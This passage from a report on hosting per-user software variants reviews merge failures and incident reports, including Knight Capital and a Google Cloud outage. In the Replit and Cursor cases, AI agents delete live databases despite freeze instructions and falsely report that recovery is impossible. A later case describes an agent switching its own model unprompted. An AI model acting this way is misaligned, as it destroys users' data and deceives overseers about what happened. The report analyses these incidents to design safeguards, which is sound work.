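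Such conflicts are very common in programs that have developed separately for a long time. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) measured how often Git could copy a patch from an original project into an altered version of it. Git failed on 64.4 percent of patches overall, and the median failure rate across the altered versions was 85.7 percent. A calendar with ten small adaptations should do much better. But even at a tenth of the overall rate, a host with 1,000 variants would have about 64 failures for every patch.

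People may respond by not updating at all. *MOVis* (2026) cites large studies in which long-lived variants rarely adopted each other's changes, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that users of outdated forks may unknowingly rely on vulnerable code. The host can reduce this danger by publishing security fixes separately. The physiotherapist could then install the invitation fix the day it came out and deal with the storage conflict later.

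The agent can resolve that conflict by replaying request 6 on top of the May release and keeping the merged code for the other adaptations. If the release already offers a ten-day repeat, the agent can drop adaptation 6. Either way, it has to convert the physiotherapist's stored rules to the host's new format, preferably in stages.

A merge without conflicts can still produce a faulty program. Suppose the May release also adds automatic reminders for every user. The new code is in a separate file, so it merges cleanly, and each patient now gets two reminders. A test from request 4 that expects exactly one reminder would detect this, but a test that only checks whether a reminder arrives would pass.

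The host should therefore run its own new tests and every adaptation's tests on a copy of the user's data. If an adaptation's test passes on the old variant and fails on the merged one, either the release or the merge caused the failure. Someone then has to decide whether the change was intentional. For example, a test that looks for the gray travel block in a particular place may fail because the host has redesigned the page.

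Variation control systems are a more organized way to maintain many versions. ECCO, which Fischer, Linsbauer and colleagues presented in 2014, compares existing variants to identify the code for each feature or combination of features. A developer can then select features for a new variant, and ECCO assembles the code and flags where it may be incomplete. This works best when variants share much of their code, and there is little to reuse if 46 agents each color appointments by patient in a different way.

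Product-line engineers also decide in advance where products may differ. The calendar's host could do the same by giving adaptations a few functions, such as one that returns all of tomorrow's appointments, and promising to keep those functions working in every release. The host could then redesign its storage in May without breaking an adaptation that uses only these functions.

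## Incident reports: changes that escaped their limits or could not be undone

Companies and regulators sometimes publish detailed accounts of software changes that went wrong. Two of the most complete either concern code written before coding agents were common or don't mention agents. They are still useful to a host because they record what the engineers could see at each stage and what happened when they tried to reverse the change. Accounts of AI agent failures usually include less of this information.

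### Knight Capital, August 2012

At Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, a reused feature flag set off a large number of unintended trades. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. Power Peg could no longer stop by itself, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

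In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. The gradual installation gave little warning of the mistake because the exchange's program didn't begin until August 1.

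That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which triggered Power Peg in the old code, so Power Peg now started on those servers too.

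Before any rollback, a host needs to check that the old code can handle the data and settings it will receive, such as the calendar's newer appointments or flags. If there is no time to check, the host can stop the faulty function first. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Between 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop new orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

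A simple run-time monitor could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it and stopped the router as soon as it traded more shares than a customer had ordered.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data on a normal trading day. Knight corrected that system but didn't check whether others could send erroneous orders. To avoid the same mistake, a host that repairs the calendar's reminders should look for any other code that still relies on a separate entry for each appointment.

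Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's outage shows that a gradual release can miss a fault even when engineers install the code everywhere as planned. The outage disrupted one company's online checkout and payments, and Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces that company's running notes alongside Google's incident report.

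Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota. On May 29, engineers added quota checks and released them region by region. The new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the rollout. The release therefore tested whether the new version could be installed safely, but not whether the new checks worked.

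On June 12, somebody entered a policy with unintended blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

| Approximate minutes after the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Google's engineers are investigating |
| 10 | They have identified the cause |
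| 25 | A switch to disable the new checks is ready to roll out |
| 40 | The switch has reached all regions, and smaller regions are recovering |
| 42 | Ventrata posts its first notice, saying its own systems remain operational |
| 60 | Google posts its first public report, and Ventrata identifies the effect on its checkout and payments |

Engineers had built the switch into the new code as a precaution, and it worked. But in some larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they shared. The program lacked a random delay between attempts, which would have spread out the load. Google had to slow the restarts, and full recovery in one region took up to two hours and forty minutes. A host that restores thousands of variants at once could overload a shared database in the same way.

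The outage also affected the tools people needed to understand it. Google's status page was down, which delayed the first public report, and some customers ran their monitoring systems on Google Cloud too. A calendar's host should run the calendar's logs and undo controls separately from the calendar itself.

According to Google's report, a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, but that depends on how engineers had used it. If they had turned it on only for internal projects, a faulty policy might have harmed only those. But if they had turned it on everywhere before the first faulty policy arrived, two weeks after the release, the flag would have offered no more protection than the switch they already had. They would still have needed to test the new checks with the kind of data that activated them.

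Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to roll out global data slowly enough to detect problems. It also planned to let requests through if a quota check fails. That makes sense for quotas, but a calendar that sent invoices whenever its invoice check failed would be dangerous, so the host has to decide for each check whether to proceed when it fails.

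Google Cloud (2026) reports that a configuration change to the safety filter for Gemini models caused errors for customers on February 27, 2026. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes. They restored the previous configuration and added capacity, and service returned to normal just under two hours after the problem began.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build and run applications by describing them to a coding agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build one. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

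According to the customer's account, published by SaaStr, this was possible because Replit used the same database for building the application and storing its live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized. He had told the agent repeatedly to stop making changes, including eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

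The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. The agent still had permission to change the database, so nothing blocked a change if it disobeyed or misunderstood the instruction. A calendar's host would have the same weakness if it told an agent not to touch patient records but gave it access to them.

The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin reported that the rollback did work, in posts reproduced by LatestLY. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent used for development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

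The reason for the deletion is less certain. The claim that the agent "panicked" comes from the agent itself, which was wrong about the rollback. Commands and database logs would be better evidence of what it did. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain its false answer about recovery.

The Stack took the incident less seriously, calling it a social media storm and suggesting that Lemkin should have read the manual. But Replit markets its agent to people without programming experience, who may have only the agent to ask for advice when something goes wrong. An undo button outside the agent's control would help them more than an explanation from the agent.

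Replit responded within days, and its current documentation shows how the design has changed.

| Weakness in July 2025 | Replit's response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One database for development and live data | Separate databases; the agent can read live data but cannot modify it | Changes to the database's structure still reach live data when the user publishes |
| False information about recovery | Easier restoration, and documentation that the agent can read | The agent may still give a wrong answer |
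| A freeze that relied on the agent's obedience | A mode for planning without changing code | SaaStr doubted that this would truly enforce a freeze |

Replit says it now warns users before publishing about changes that could remove data, and users must approve those changes. They can first test the application on a converted copy of the live database. But they still need to understand what they are approving. If someone renames a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in it. A physiotherapist who only asked for a clearer label might not see why the confirmation matters.

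The same page describes an older system in which copying an application also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same data. Until Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026, a change that one owner's agent made to the data could have affected somebody else's application. Separate code is therefore not enough to isolate one user's variant from another's.

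Replit now restores code and development databases together from the same checkpoint, which avoids a mismatch between old code and new data.

### Incidents in 2026

An agent in the code editor Cursor also deleted live data in April 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that it wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS, a startup, and says the agent deleted the backups as well. These accounts are much weaker evidence than the SEC's order, because Mallett wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product and Smith's is a blog post written months later.

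In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test environment and destroyed its database. Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (in Russian), adds that backups restored only some of the data and that the developer had given the agent unrestricted rights. Lemkin had been luckier because his agent could not or did not destroy Replit's backups. A host should keep backups where the agent has no permission to delete them, and regularly test that they can fully restore a variant.

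In all these cases, the agent damaged data. If an agent altered itself instead, the host's earlier tests might no longer apply. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) describes the nearest example, in which the AI lab Irregular observed an agent switching its underlying model without human instruction. If a calendar's agent did this, the host could detect the switch from a provenance record of both the requested model and the one used. The host could also remove the agent's permission to choose a model.

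None of these incidents involved an application that gave each user their own variant, so none is a documented case of a variant drifting over months of requests. They show dangers that such an application would share with other software.

### One documented failure and the missing total

A single reliable report can disprove a belief that a practice is always safe. Knight's loss shows that removing new code can make an emergency worse, and Google's outage shows that a region-by-region release can finish without running the code that later fails. A host can check its own system for both weaknesses before an incident.

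To estimate how often such failures occur, however, the host needs to know how many similar changes succeeded. Collections of incidents do not provide that number, and they may not agree on the number of failures either. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to Mawson (2026) in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells AI security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The Vienna total is smaller even though it also includes cyber intrusions, so the gap probably reflects differences in how the two groups find and select cases.

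Surveys can suggest that a problem is common without measuring the risk of a single change. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey finding that four in five organizations had experienced outages caused by AI code. That result could arise if each organization had made about 15 changes, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of causing an outage, or about 1,600 changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

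### Why slow drift rarely becomes an incident

Knight's failure moved share prices and attracted a regulator, Google's interrupted other companies' businesses, and Lemkin was already describing his experiment on social media when the agent deleted his data. A physiotherapist's calendar that stops reminding weekly patients would not attract this kind of public attention. The first sign might be a few missed appointments, and the physiotherapist could reasonably assume that the patients forgot.

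Even a user who notices the missing reminders may not connect them with a request made a month earlier. If the user contacts the host, support staff see one person's problem in a program that nobody else runs. Other variants may have similar faults with different symptoms, so the complaints don't look like a single outage. The host may repair each fault separately and have little reason to publish anything.

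These losses of information multiply. Suppose 1,000 variants develop a serious fault, a quarter of their users notice, and half of those users contact the host. The host traces one in five complaints to an adaptation and publishes one in a hundred of the traced cases. At these invented rates, the 1,000 faulty variants would produce an average of 0.25 public reports.

A host can get a better estimate by choosing variants at random and testing them whether or not anyone has complained. If it checks 300 and finds no failures, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its variants have faults that those tests would detect. To find the missing reminders, the tests would have to include weekly patients and cover at least a full day.
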